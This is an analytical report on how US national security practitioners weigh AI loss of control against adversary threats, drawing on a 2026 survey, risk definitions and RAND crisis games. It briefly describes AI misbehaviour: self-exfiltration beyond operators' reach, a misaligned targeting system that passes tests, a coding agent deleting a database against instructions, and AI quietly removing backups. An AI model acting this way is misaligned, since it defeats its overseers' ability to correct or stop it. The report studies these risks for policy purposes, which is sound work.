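# How National Security Professionals Weigh AI Loss of Control Against Adversary Threats

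## What is being weighed, and how a ranking can be measured

Defense, intelligence and foreign policy professionals have to plan for two dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their own side's systems may behave in ways nobody intended, and a rival state or group may gain better systems or use its existing ones as weapons. Money, testing time and senior attention that go to one danger are often unavailable for the other, so anyone who runs a security institution ends up ranking the two, even if they never write the ranking down.

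National security professionals' answers can look contradictory. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed 111 US practitioners. The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. Yet when the same people picked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72 percent included hostile use of AI, more than chose any other threat on the list.

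A respondent who sees a one-in-three chance of AI slipping human control may not rank it as a top threat, because the question, as reported, set no level of harm. One respondent could answer 33 percent while picturing a software agent that runs loose for an afternoon, and another while picturing the end of human self-government. Answers depend heavily on what people mean by "loss of control" and on what kind of question they are answering.

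### The dangers and their names

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Suppose a military cyber unit runs a model against foreign networks, and the model copies itself to a server beyond the unit's reach and keeps operating from there. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this as self-exfiltration, in which the operators lose most of their usual means of changing the model or shutting it down.

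Loss of control can also happen slowly. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) separates losing control *of* AI, where a system gets past its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, where people gradually hand over decisions. If a headquarters' planning software works so fast that the commander approves orders without time to understand them, the headquarters is well on the way to losing control to AI.

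There is no agreed definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under the definition in the International AI Safety Report, a multi-country scientific review, there must be no clear path to regaining control. A coding agent that wiped a production database after its users had told it to change nothing arguably meets the European definition but clearly doesn't meet the report's. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers events that cause less than roughly $1.4 billion in economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded"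 loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, with harm up to human extinction.

They also found that defense documents use "loss of control" to mean other things, including an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. So a general and an AI researcher could agree that they fear loss of control most while having nearly opposite events in mind.

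An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, without an enemy having caused it to. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things. Greater capability would help a system that was merely weak, but it makes this one better at finding the wrong targets. Testing may miss the fault, because a system with the wrong aim can behave correctly as long as the tests resemble its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. In war, an enemy has every reason to create conditions that differ from those in training.

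A misaligned system won't necessarily escape control, because its operators may notice the problem and switch it off. Control can also fail without misalignment, if a system malfunctions or if commanders delegate too much to one that follows their instructions.

An AI accident is unintended harm from an AI system, whether caused by misalignment, plain error or an operator who trusts a bad output. One example would be an air-defense crew firing on a friendly jet because a classifier labeled it an incoming missile. The precedents come from conventional software. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let a Scud through at Dhahran, killing 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. As CNAS points out, engineers can check what conventional software will do by tracing its explicit rules. They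 cannot do this with a neural network, whose behavior emerges from as many as trillions of learned numbers.

Adversary threat is danger from a hostile state or group, through its own AI capability or its use of AI as a weapon. For example, China's People's Liberation Army has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. If that lets Chinese commanders read a crisis faster than American ones, the United States faces an adversary threat even though nobody has attacked. Adversarial misuse is narrower and covers only deliberate hostile use, as when a foreign military's hackers use AI to find a flaw in a logistics network and break in through it. Seventy-two percent of the survey's respondents chose adversarial misuse, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues illustrate with AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons. That result is therefore weak evidence of how much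 respondents fear a Chinese lead.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Analysts commonly sort AI risks into misuse, where a person does harm on purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last link in a chain of causes. They added a third category, structural risk, which covers how technology and competition shape each other's dangers.

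A technology can do structural harm even when it works as designed and no one misuses it. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, though historians still argue over how much this contributed to the war. In their AI example, better data processing lets one state track another's nuclear missiles and submarines. The second state might then doubt that its forces would survive a first strike, and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis.

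Competition can also cause accidents. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see the same pressures in military autonomy, where no regulator can restrain the competitors. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who said the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage because "they're operating at machine speed."

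A rival's progress makes delay look risky, so officials field a system sooner, with less testing or with a safeguard switched off. This raises the chance of an accident, and the rival sees the new system and hurries in turn. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) treat such racing, by companies or by states, as a separate risk called competitive dynamics, because it makes the release of unsafe and error-prone systems more likely. They asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks, and competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at about 17 percent if nobody adds new safeguards, and at 7 percent if governments and companies make pragmatic efforts.

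The two dangers are therefore linked. An official who ranks the rival first and responds only by moving faster increases the risk of losing control of AI, but slowing everything down may widen the rival's lead. Some measures, such as funding for testing, can reduce both dangers. According to CNAS, many of the same tools detect both models that an enemy has tampered with and models that have gone wrong on their own.

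### Who is doing the ranking

The national security profession includes serving officers, civilian officials, intelligence analysts, former officials, and the think-tank experts who advise them. They differ in how directly they are involved in decisions. A serving officer works within doctrine and may be guarded with a pollster. A former under secretary can speak freely but no longer makes official decisions, and a think-tank specialist on AI has usually chosen the subject because it seemed important.

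The mix of respondents affects the result. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 87 percent of respondents served or had served in the US government, including retired generals and former assistant secretaries. But 55 percent listed technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, compared with 35 percent for defense, command and weapons. Company engineers and academic AI researchers mostly belong to a different population, the one Saeri and colleagues drew on, though the two overlap. Tkeshelashvili is also listed as a contributor to that study.

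### Three kinds of evidence

A stated ranking is the order people give when asked in a survey or an interview. Researchers can put the same question to many people and compare the answers. But respondents don't have to act on their answers, so someone can call for caution in a survey and approve a rushed deployment the next day. Recruitment and survey design also affect the results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited a convenience sample through professional networks and referrals, and it probably leans toward people who already take AI risk seriously. Every respondent saw the options in the same order, which may have favored the early ones. Of the 111 respondents, 16 answered in an interview, where people are tempted to give the respectable answer.

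Stated rankings also become outdated. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the survey results, Tkeshelashvili said that the recent loss-of-control incidents at AI companies all happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced it.

A conjoint experiment removes some of these problems. The researcher shows people pairs of options, such as two weapons with randomly varied accuracy and human supervision, and works out from their choices how much each feature matters to them. Respondents never have to state a ranking, but they are still choosing between hypothetical weapons.

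A simulated ranking is the priority people give each danger when they act in an exercise. Players receive news of a crisis and must decide quickly. Someone who would mark both dangers "very serious" on a form has to choose whether to shut down a misbehaving system while a rival advances. Exercises can also expose ignorance that a questionnaire hides. After running two exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reported a real gap in knowledge about what losing control would entail. The main weakness of exercises is that the designer decides which danger turns up, how clear the evidence is and what the players may do about it. There are also few players, and their mistakes don't harm their countries.

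A revealed ranking is the order of risks implied by actual rules, spending and sanctions. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." CNAS quotes this line and calls the urgency appropriate, but argues that alignment will matter more as systems improve. The line is only a statement, but it directs a department that buys and fields weapons. The department's contracts and test requirements show how far it follows that direction.

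Evidence of this kind is hard to fake, but it is also hard to interpret. A department may appear to spend little on loss of control because its leaders think the danger is small, because Congress gave them another task, because nobody knows what to buy, or because the spending is secret. An institution's ranking may also differ from its staff's. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, who heads IST, write in their foreword to the survey that practitioners have largely reached the right verdict on AI, but that this has not been enough to move their institutions.

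### Four different questions

Someone who asks which danger is greater may want to know how likely each one is, how bad it would be, how soon people must act, or whose job it is to address it. Each question can produce a different ranking.

Likelihood and severity are the easiest to combine. A common rule in risk management, which Saeri and colleagues cite from an international standard, is to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood:

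expected harm = probability × severity

In an invented example, loss of control has a 33 percent chance of happening and would cost $1 billion, so its expected harm is $0.33 billion. A hostile AI-enabled attack has a 5 percent chance and would cost $100 billion, so its expected harm is $5 billion, about fifteen times as much even though the attack is far less likely. If the two costs were swapped, loss of control would have the greater expected harm, by an even wider margin.

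Respondents to the 2026 survey seem to distinguish likelihood from severity. Only 26 percent put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050 at 10 percent or higher, even though that question allowed more time than the one about control and covered every way AI might cause the deaths. Many respondents evidently expect some loss of control that falls well short of mass death.

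Ranking risks by concern can also produce a different order from ranking them by severity. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when the experts named their top concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. Part of the gap may arise because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, while everyone could name concerns. The researchers also suggest that people weigh factors that a severity scale leaves out.

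The formula does not include urgency. A danger is urgent when waiting would remove the chance to prevent it. Even a distant danger can be urgent if preparation takes years or the warning will be short. The Delphi panel judged 2025 to 2030 as a single period, so its ratings don't distinguish a danger expected in the first year from one expected in the fifth, and they exclude anything after 2030. A planner could, without contradiction, rank the rival first in this year's budget and loss of control first over twenty years.

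Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility for a risk into the capability to address it, the obligation to take the lead on it, and causal influence over the harm. Their experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. In defense, these elements can fall to different organizations. If a defense ministry puts a flawed model into a weapon, the ministry causes the harm, but the company that trained the model has the skill to repair it.

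Intelligence agencies are responsible for watching for adversary threats, and military commands for planning against them, but respondents told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that there is no framework, threshold or process for turning a warning sign of loss of control into a decision. An official who thinks loss of control is both likely and grave may still leave it off a list of national security threats because they consider it the AI laboratories' responsibility. The word "threat" may also lead officials to leave it off, since security analysts learn to judge threats by an opponent's capability and intent, and a malfunction involves no opponent.

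## The 2026 survey of 111 US national security practitioners

AI researchers have answered many surveys about the dangers of AI, but when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues planned their survey, they knew of no public one that had put such questions to the people who run US national security. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026), an account of the launch event, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions and advised on the questionnaire, had found this group very hard to reach. The survey is the best public evidence of how national security professionals say they rank AI loss of control against adversary threats, though some of the people who produced it have overstated what it shows.

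### Who answered

IST started the project in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The team began drafting and piloting the questions in January 2026 and collected answers from April 30 to July 15. It sent 350 invitations through professional contacts, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who finished. Of the 111 people who finished, 16 were interviewed and the other 95 filled in an online form designed to take 30 to 50 minutes.

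The survey had more than 70 questions. All respondents received the sections on general risks, AI progress, warfare and policy. In the optional sections, 42 people took the one on cybersecurity, 42 the one on nuclear weapons, and 25 the one on chemical and biological weapons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculate each percentage from the people who gave a valid answer to that question, so a percentage may be based on 111 people or on a few dozen.

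Eighty-seven percent of respondents had served in government, for a median of ten years, and nearly a quarter of them had served 20 or more. Of this group, 47 percent had worked at the Pentagon, 36 percent at the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 percent in an intelligence agency. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, described nearly half of respondents as current or former Defense Department staff. That is slightly too high, because the 47 percent covers only respondents who had served in government. About 45 people, or 41 percent of the full sample, had worked at the Pentagon. Only about 20 had worked in an intelligence agency.

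More than 93 percent of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. The results therefore describe national security professionals who already deal with AI rather than the profession as a whole, though this group's views may matter more for policy.

### Threats to the country

Respondents ranked their top three threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse came first at 72 percent, followed by automated disinformation and narrative manipulation at 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and "ceding agency," the survey's term for people gradually handing over decisions to AI, drew 39 percent each.

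Respondents put adversaries first by a wide margin on this question. Disinformation often comes from hostile states too, and vulnerabilities in AI systems matter mostly because someone may exploit them. Only "ceding agency" is clearly about loss of control, and it describes a gradual loss.

A respondent who feared a misaligned system may have had no suitable answer to choose. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues name four options in their text, and the Institute for Security and Technology's press release adds a fifth, AI's ability to infer sensitive information, which 6 percent put in their top three. None of the five is misalignment or an AI system escaping its operators. If everyone ranked three threats, the shares should add up to 300 percent, but these five add up to only 207. The other 93 points must be spread over at least three more options, since none of those drew more than 39 percent.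 If misalignment was among them, it drew no larger a share than ceding agency did.

The breadth of the answer options also matters. Someone worried about a lone extremist with a pathogen and someone worried about Chinese hackers could both choose "adversarial misuse," while fears about control may have been split among several narrower options or covered by only one. The 72 percent figure is good evidence that these practitioners take hostile use of AI very seriously, but much weaker evidence that they compared it with misalignment and found misalignment less dangerous.

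Respondents also expressed concern about misuse in the optional sections. Of the 25 people who answered the chemical and biological section, 33 percent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons development, and another 37 percent thought it would within two or three years. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity section, 90 percent rated the use of AI to find and weaponize software flaws a high or critical risk, and 57 percent expected AI to favor attackers in the near term.

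### Risks of putting AI into the military

The order changed when respondents again ranked their top three concerns, this time about integrating AI into the military. The highest-ranked concern, which 62 percent put in their top three, was AI speeding up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can control. Fully autonomous weapons that kill without human authorization came second, followed by adversary AI eroding US technological superiority. Enemy drone swarms and "algorithmic and system failures" that start an unintended escalation ranked lower. No respondent chose the option of having no concerns.

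This question is the closest the survey comes to a direct comparison, because its list of answers included both a rival's AI advantage and the loss of human control. Respondents ranked the two answers about human control above the rival's advantage. Both describe people giving up control, not misaligned AI. Software that proposes a new strike every few seconds can work too fast for a commander to keep up while doing exactly what its designers intended, and a military may want such software because its rival has it. The answer closest to an AI accident, system failures causing escalation, ranked below the rival's advantage.

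The wording probably accounts for some of the difference between the two lists. "Threats to US national security" makes people think of enemies, while "military integration" makes them think of what their own side is about to do, so the same person could give both answers without changing their mind.

The two rankings also use different measures. For the general threats, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report the share of people who put an answer in their top three. For the military concerns they mainly report a mean score, in which a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one, and anything else zero:

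mean score = (3 × first places + 2 × second places + third places) ÷ number of respondents

The two measures can disagree. Suppose ten officials rank a list that includes enemy swarms and autonomous weapons:

| Concern | First | Second | Third | Not in top three | Top-three share | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy swarms | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 70% | 0.9 |
| Autonomous weapons | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 1.5 |

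Swarms rank highest by share because most of the officials worry about them a little, while autonomous weapons have the highest mean score because half the group ranks them first. Both measures are valid, but the mean gives more weight to strong concern and assumes that a first place counts exactly as much as three third places. Ranking by share might have changed where a rival's technological advantage placed in the military list.

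### How likely loss of control seemed

The median estimate of the chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but answers clustered toward the high and low ends. Roughly a quarter of respondents gave 15 percent or less, and another quarter gave 75 percent or more. A plan based on a chance of "about a third" would therefore reflect the views of few respondents. There was more agreement that the risk isn't negligible, since 87 percent put it at 10 percent or higher.

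IST's full report describes the event as AI operating "outside human control," while its press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it." The second event is far graver and much closer to the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, and a one-in-three chance of it would be a remarkable forecast. The press release also treats the median as a share of respondents, stating that 33 percent of them expected the scenario to occur. Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. That is wrong, because a median of 33 percent means that at least half of them thought it more likely not to happen.

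Respondents' forecasts of AI progress help explain the high estimates. The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032 and systems well beyond that by 2038, though 20 people said AI would never get well beyond human level. If the median forecasts are right, AI will be far more capable than it was in spring 2026 for several of the next ten years. Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent skeptical.

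Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents lacked confidence in operators' ability to recover an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Only the 42 people in the cybersecurity section answered this question. About 20 said recovery depended entirely on how the system was built, about 11 were not confident or thought it might be impossible, a similar number were somewhat confident, and nobody was highly confident. The paper's conclusion is a reasonable reading of cyber specialists' opinion, but the other 69 respondents gave no view.

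All these numbers are probably rough. For the forecasts of AI progress, each respondent gave three dates: one by which they saw a 10 percent chance of the event, one for 50 percent and one for 90 percent. About one respondent in six gave dates in an impossible order. Seventeen mixed them up, for example by giving a 10 percent chance by 2035 but a 50 percent chance by 2030, and two more gave them exactly backward. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sensibly kept the middle date and dropped the other two where they couldn't tell what the person meant. They couldn't run a similar check on the single figure for loss of control. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the chance of AI doom at 10 to 20 percent, said that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess," as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

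Respondents were less pessimistic about mass death. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent.

### The 61 percent headline

IST's project, the AI Risk Barometer, was inspired by the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to consider the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and whether to go ahead anyway. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate to gain the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI. This was the survey's most direct question about weighing the dangers of AI against the disadvantages of falling behind.

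Respondents differed widely on how much risk they would accept. The largest group, 35 percent, would accept only a risk below 1 percent. Another 26 percent would accept a risk of 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept 20 percent or more. And 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with their estimate of the risk of the ten-million-death catastrophe. In the survey's best-known result, 61 percent put the risk at or above the level they would accept. That percentage is based on only the 56 respondents who gave a concrete answer to both questions. The full report includes this number, but most retellings leave it out.

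| Estimated risk, compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above it | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| Below it | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to one or both questions | 55 | n/a | 50% |

Thirty-four people, or 31 percent of the sample, put the risk at or above their limit. Shanahan and Reiner's foreword incorrectly calls them "a majority of respondents." If everyone in the bottom row had given concrete answers, the share could have been anywhere from 31 to 80 percent. People who decline to put a number on catastrophe may well differ from those who give one, so there is no safe way to estimate the missing answers.

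Whether a majority estimated a risk above their own limit depends on how the nine people in the middle are counted. Respondents chose ranges, not exact figures, so a person who estimated a 2 percent risk and would accept 4 percent could have chosen the same range for both. If the nine are left out, 25 of the 56, less than half, estimated a risk clearly above their own limit.

Even among the 56, the result doesn't show whether respondents considered loss of control a greater threat than the adversary. The question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, presumably including a terrorist attack with a pathogen designed using AI. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili nevertheless described the result as being about humans losing control of AI. The comparison also relies on estimates of the total risk from AI, some of which would remain if the United States gave up on leadership, because other countries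 would keep building. Someone could consider the risk unacceptably high and still want the United States to stay ahead because they think a Chinese lead would increase it.

The result shows that a good number of people who work on national security and AI, and who were willing to give figures, think their country is taking a risk they wouldn't choose to take. This is worth knowing whether or not they are a majority.

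### Speed, safety and limits on use

Respondents also answered a simpler question about the balance between the speed of AI development and safety. Thirty-eight percent chose "balanced," 32 percent favored safety and 29 percent favored speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accurately describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, since the gap between the two sides is about three people. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of around nine points on each figure. More respondents strongly prioritized safety (12 percent) than speed (2 percent), and almost all of those who favored speed only leaned that way.

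The respondents' worry is narrower than a general fear of AI. Only 2 percent thought AI offered the US military no significant opportunities. When asked which kind of system developers should prioritize, only 10 percent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Systems that are general-purpose but not highly autonomous got 28 percent, as did systems that are highly autonomous but not general-purpose, and systems with neither property got 22 percent.

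They also supported specific prohibitions. Nearly everyone wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Seventy percent would forbid AI from starting military actions that could escalate between states, and 67 percent would forbid autonomous cyber operations. Fewer, 56 percent, would ban weapons that kill without human authorization, even though these ranked second among the military concerns. Quite a few evidently see such weapons as dangerous but won't rule them out, perhaps because they expect an enemy to have them.

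The top military concern was decisions made too fast for human command, while the most common answer about gaps in defending against AI threats, at 59 percent, was slow response. Wanting institutions to react faster is compatible with wanting people to keep control of weapons, but the two goals will often conflict in a budget or a procurement rule. The survey had no question about which should take priority.

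Most respondents (54 percent) also expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 percent expected AI to reduce it. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. Some of those who gave qualified answers doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

### What respondents wrote

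When asked an open-ended question about the biggest gap in the security community's understanding of AI, respondents most often wrote about pace, saying that the community assumes it has more time than it does. Many others pointed to missing technical expertise and testing capacity. These complaints can support either side, since a person who thinks the government is too slow may want it to deploy AI sooner or to prepare sooner for its failures.

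Some respondents thought the community was too fearful. One wrote that leadership had "focused too much on the risk" and that this limited the ability to innovate. Another argued that the military won't integrate AI successfully unless it is willing to experiment and sometimes fail. A vocal minority saw US primacy as the real opportunity. These respondents saw more danger in the US military hesitating while others learn.

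Others thought the community wasn't fearful enough. One saw AI "getting more powerful and dangerous sooner." Several described loss of control as gradual, and one worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI," including backups that AI had quietly removed and human skills that had weakened. Some would move resources into arms control, even if that meant less raw capability.

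A third group rejected the premises of the argument. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote, referring to human-level and superhuman AI. Some suspected companies adjust the definitions of these terms to attract investment. Others thought loss of control unlikely, or argued that people can still manage systems that have no will of their own. One respondent questioned the focus on the US–China contest over frontier AI, suggesting the decisive competition may be over whose models become standard infrastructure in third countries.

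The researchers used language models to find themes in the written answers, then read the full text to check and refine the results. They seldom give counts, so it is hard to tell how many respondents held each view. In their summary, they write that "most" respondents thought the community doesn't take misalignment and the erosion of human oversight seriously enough, but in the detailed finding they attribute the hardest safety questions to "a smaller but insistent group." The title of IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, comes from a single respondent's comment. The written answers show which arguments practitioners are making but are poor evidence of which are most widely held.

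### The sample, the timing and the funder

Recruitment probably raised the risk estimates. About two-thirds of the people IST invited did not complete the survey, and people who consider AI overhyped have little reason to spend 50 minutes answering questions about superintelligence. The effect on the ranking is less clear, because people drawn to AI policy include both those who worry about losing control and those who worry about China.

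The fixed order of answer options could easily explain a difference of a few points between answers, but it is unlikely to explain the 33-point gap between adversarial misuse and ceding agency.

Events may also have influenced the answers. The survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model, which it withheld. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* took that decision as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. Respondents who read the same news may have been thinking about AI-enabled hacking.

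FLI's role deserves some suspicion because it isn't a neutral sponsor. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. FLI was both a funder and a partner in the project, and its national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, spoke at the launch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), published before anyone took the survey, listed a catastrophic loss-of-control scenario and policymakers' appetite for risk among the subjects of study. The partners' interests thus helped set the agenda, and may have influenced which results received the most attention.

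There is less sign of influence on the answers. IST prominently reported a ranking of threats that would have disappointed an organization hoping to show that security officials put loss of control first. The full report also includes the numbers needed to break down the 61 percent. IST states that the report's authors alone are responsible for the analysis.

News outlets emphasized different findings. Nextgov, where DiMolfetta writes, put the chance of losing control of AI in its headline. Cybersecurity Dive led with slow response and missing legal frameworks, and gave the most space to the government's inability to check what AI companies tell it. Both accounts are fair to the survey, but they would give readers different ideas of what worries the profession.

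All the respondents were based in the United States, and officials elsewhere may rank the dangers differently, especially in countries with no prospect of leading in AI. A national threat list can also include unreliable AI explicitly. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes an Australian study in which 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five national-scale threats, one of which was "unreliable agent actions." A US survey that listed that option alongside adversarial misuse would answer much of what the IST survey leaves open.

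### How AI experts answered similar questions

It is unclear whether security practitioners fear AI more or less than the people who build and study it, because few of the questions asked of the two groups are similar enough to compare.

The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, whereas only 26 percent of the security practitioners saw a chance that high by 2050. The two studies used very different thresholds for catastrophe. The IST question required ten million deaths. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the Delphi study counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than one million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, so a single very expensive cyberattack could qualify without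 killing anyone.

The two groups agree more on hostile uses of AI and their targets. The Delphi experts named the information sector and national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risk, which fits the practitioners' concern about disinformation and misuse.

AI researchers appear more worried about extinction than security practitioners, most of whom put its probability below 1 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that in a poll by the research group AI Impacts, half of the researchers gave a probability of 5 percent or more to AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." That question also covered a future in which AI rules and everyone survives. Security practitioners answered a separate question about AI outside human control, and gave that outcome high probabilities. Part of the gap may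 come from how each survey divided the possibilities. The article also criticizes how the AI Impacts poll framed its question.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. One open-ended question asked what worried them most about AI, and the team sorted the answers by hand. Existential threat did not dominate, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Similarly, 87 percent of practitioners in the IST survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of losing control when asked for a number, but they mentioned pace and expertise more often than loss of control when they described their community's blind spots in their own words. The two results are only loosely comparable, because a blind spot isn't the same as a worry. Still, people in both professions seem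 to express more concern about catastrophe when asked about it directly than they volunteer.

Foreign policy specialists disagree about what kind of adversary to expect. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, 46 percent thought the ability to develop frontier AI would still be limited to a few actors in 2035, and 54 percent thought it would spread to dozens of states and other groups. The adversary threat comes mostly from China if the ability stays concentrated, but if it spreads, keeping a lead over China does little to stop the misuse that IST's respondents put first.

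The widest apparent gap between AI researchers and security practitioners is over slowing down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In IST's survey, 32 percent of security practitioners leaned toward safety or strongly prioritized it. Practitioners may be less willing to slow down because their work focuses on rivals. But another 38 percent chose "balanced," which may include people who would accept some slowing. Sandle's report also dates from November 2026, after a summer of AI incidents that IST's respondents had not yet seen.

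## Crisis exercises on rogue AI agents and on a Chinese lead

Since early 2025 RAND, a nonprofit US research organization, has run crisis games in which current and former officials and outside experts advise an imaginary president about a sudden development in AI. The scenarios include AI agents that have escaped human control and a Chinese crash program to build human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). In autumn 2025 Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

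Girven says the aim of these RAND games was preparedness, which meant learning what officials would need to know and have on hand. RAND did not design them to find out which danger officials fear more, so any ranking has to be inferred from what the players proposed and what they were willing to give up for it.

### How the games work

RAND calls these crisis games "Day After" exercises. It first used the format to study nuclear proliferation, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. In the standard version, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

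An expert opens with a briefing on the crisis, based on invented intelligence and news reports, and takes questions. The players then work out what has happened and what it means for US security. Next they discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, consider the likely consequences, and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn, a new briefing changes the situation, usually for the worse. The players repeat these steps and then look back at their first advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

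The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like the present one, so players can't rely on tools the government doesn't have. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later identify the judgments it depended on.

### A cyberattack with no known attacker

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the rogue-agent scenario, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Players first hear that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them.

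Every group argued about who the culprit was, and the players clearly thought a lot depended on the answer. The main suspects were China, terrorists and a rogue AI agent. Smith and colleagues don't report how many players favored each, so these runs give no evidence on whether officials blame China by reflex.

| Believed attacker | Response the players favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
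| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

The players saw that these responses were mutually exclusive. A government rushing forces toward Taiwan will have trouble persuading Beijing to cooperate on securing computer networks.

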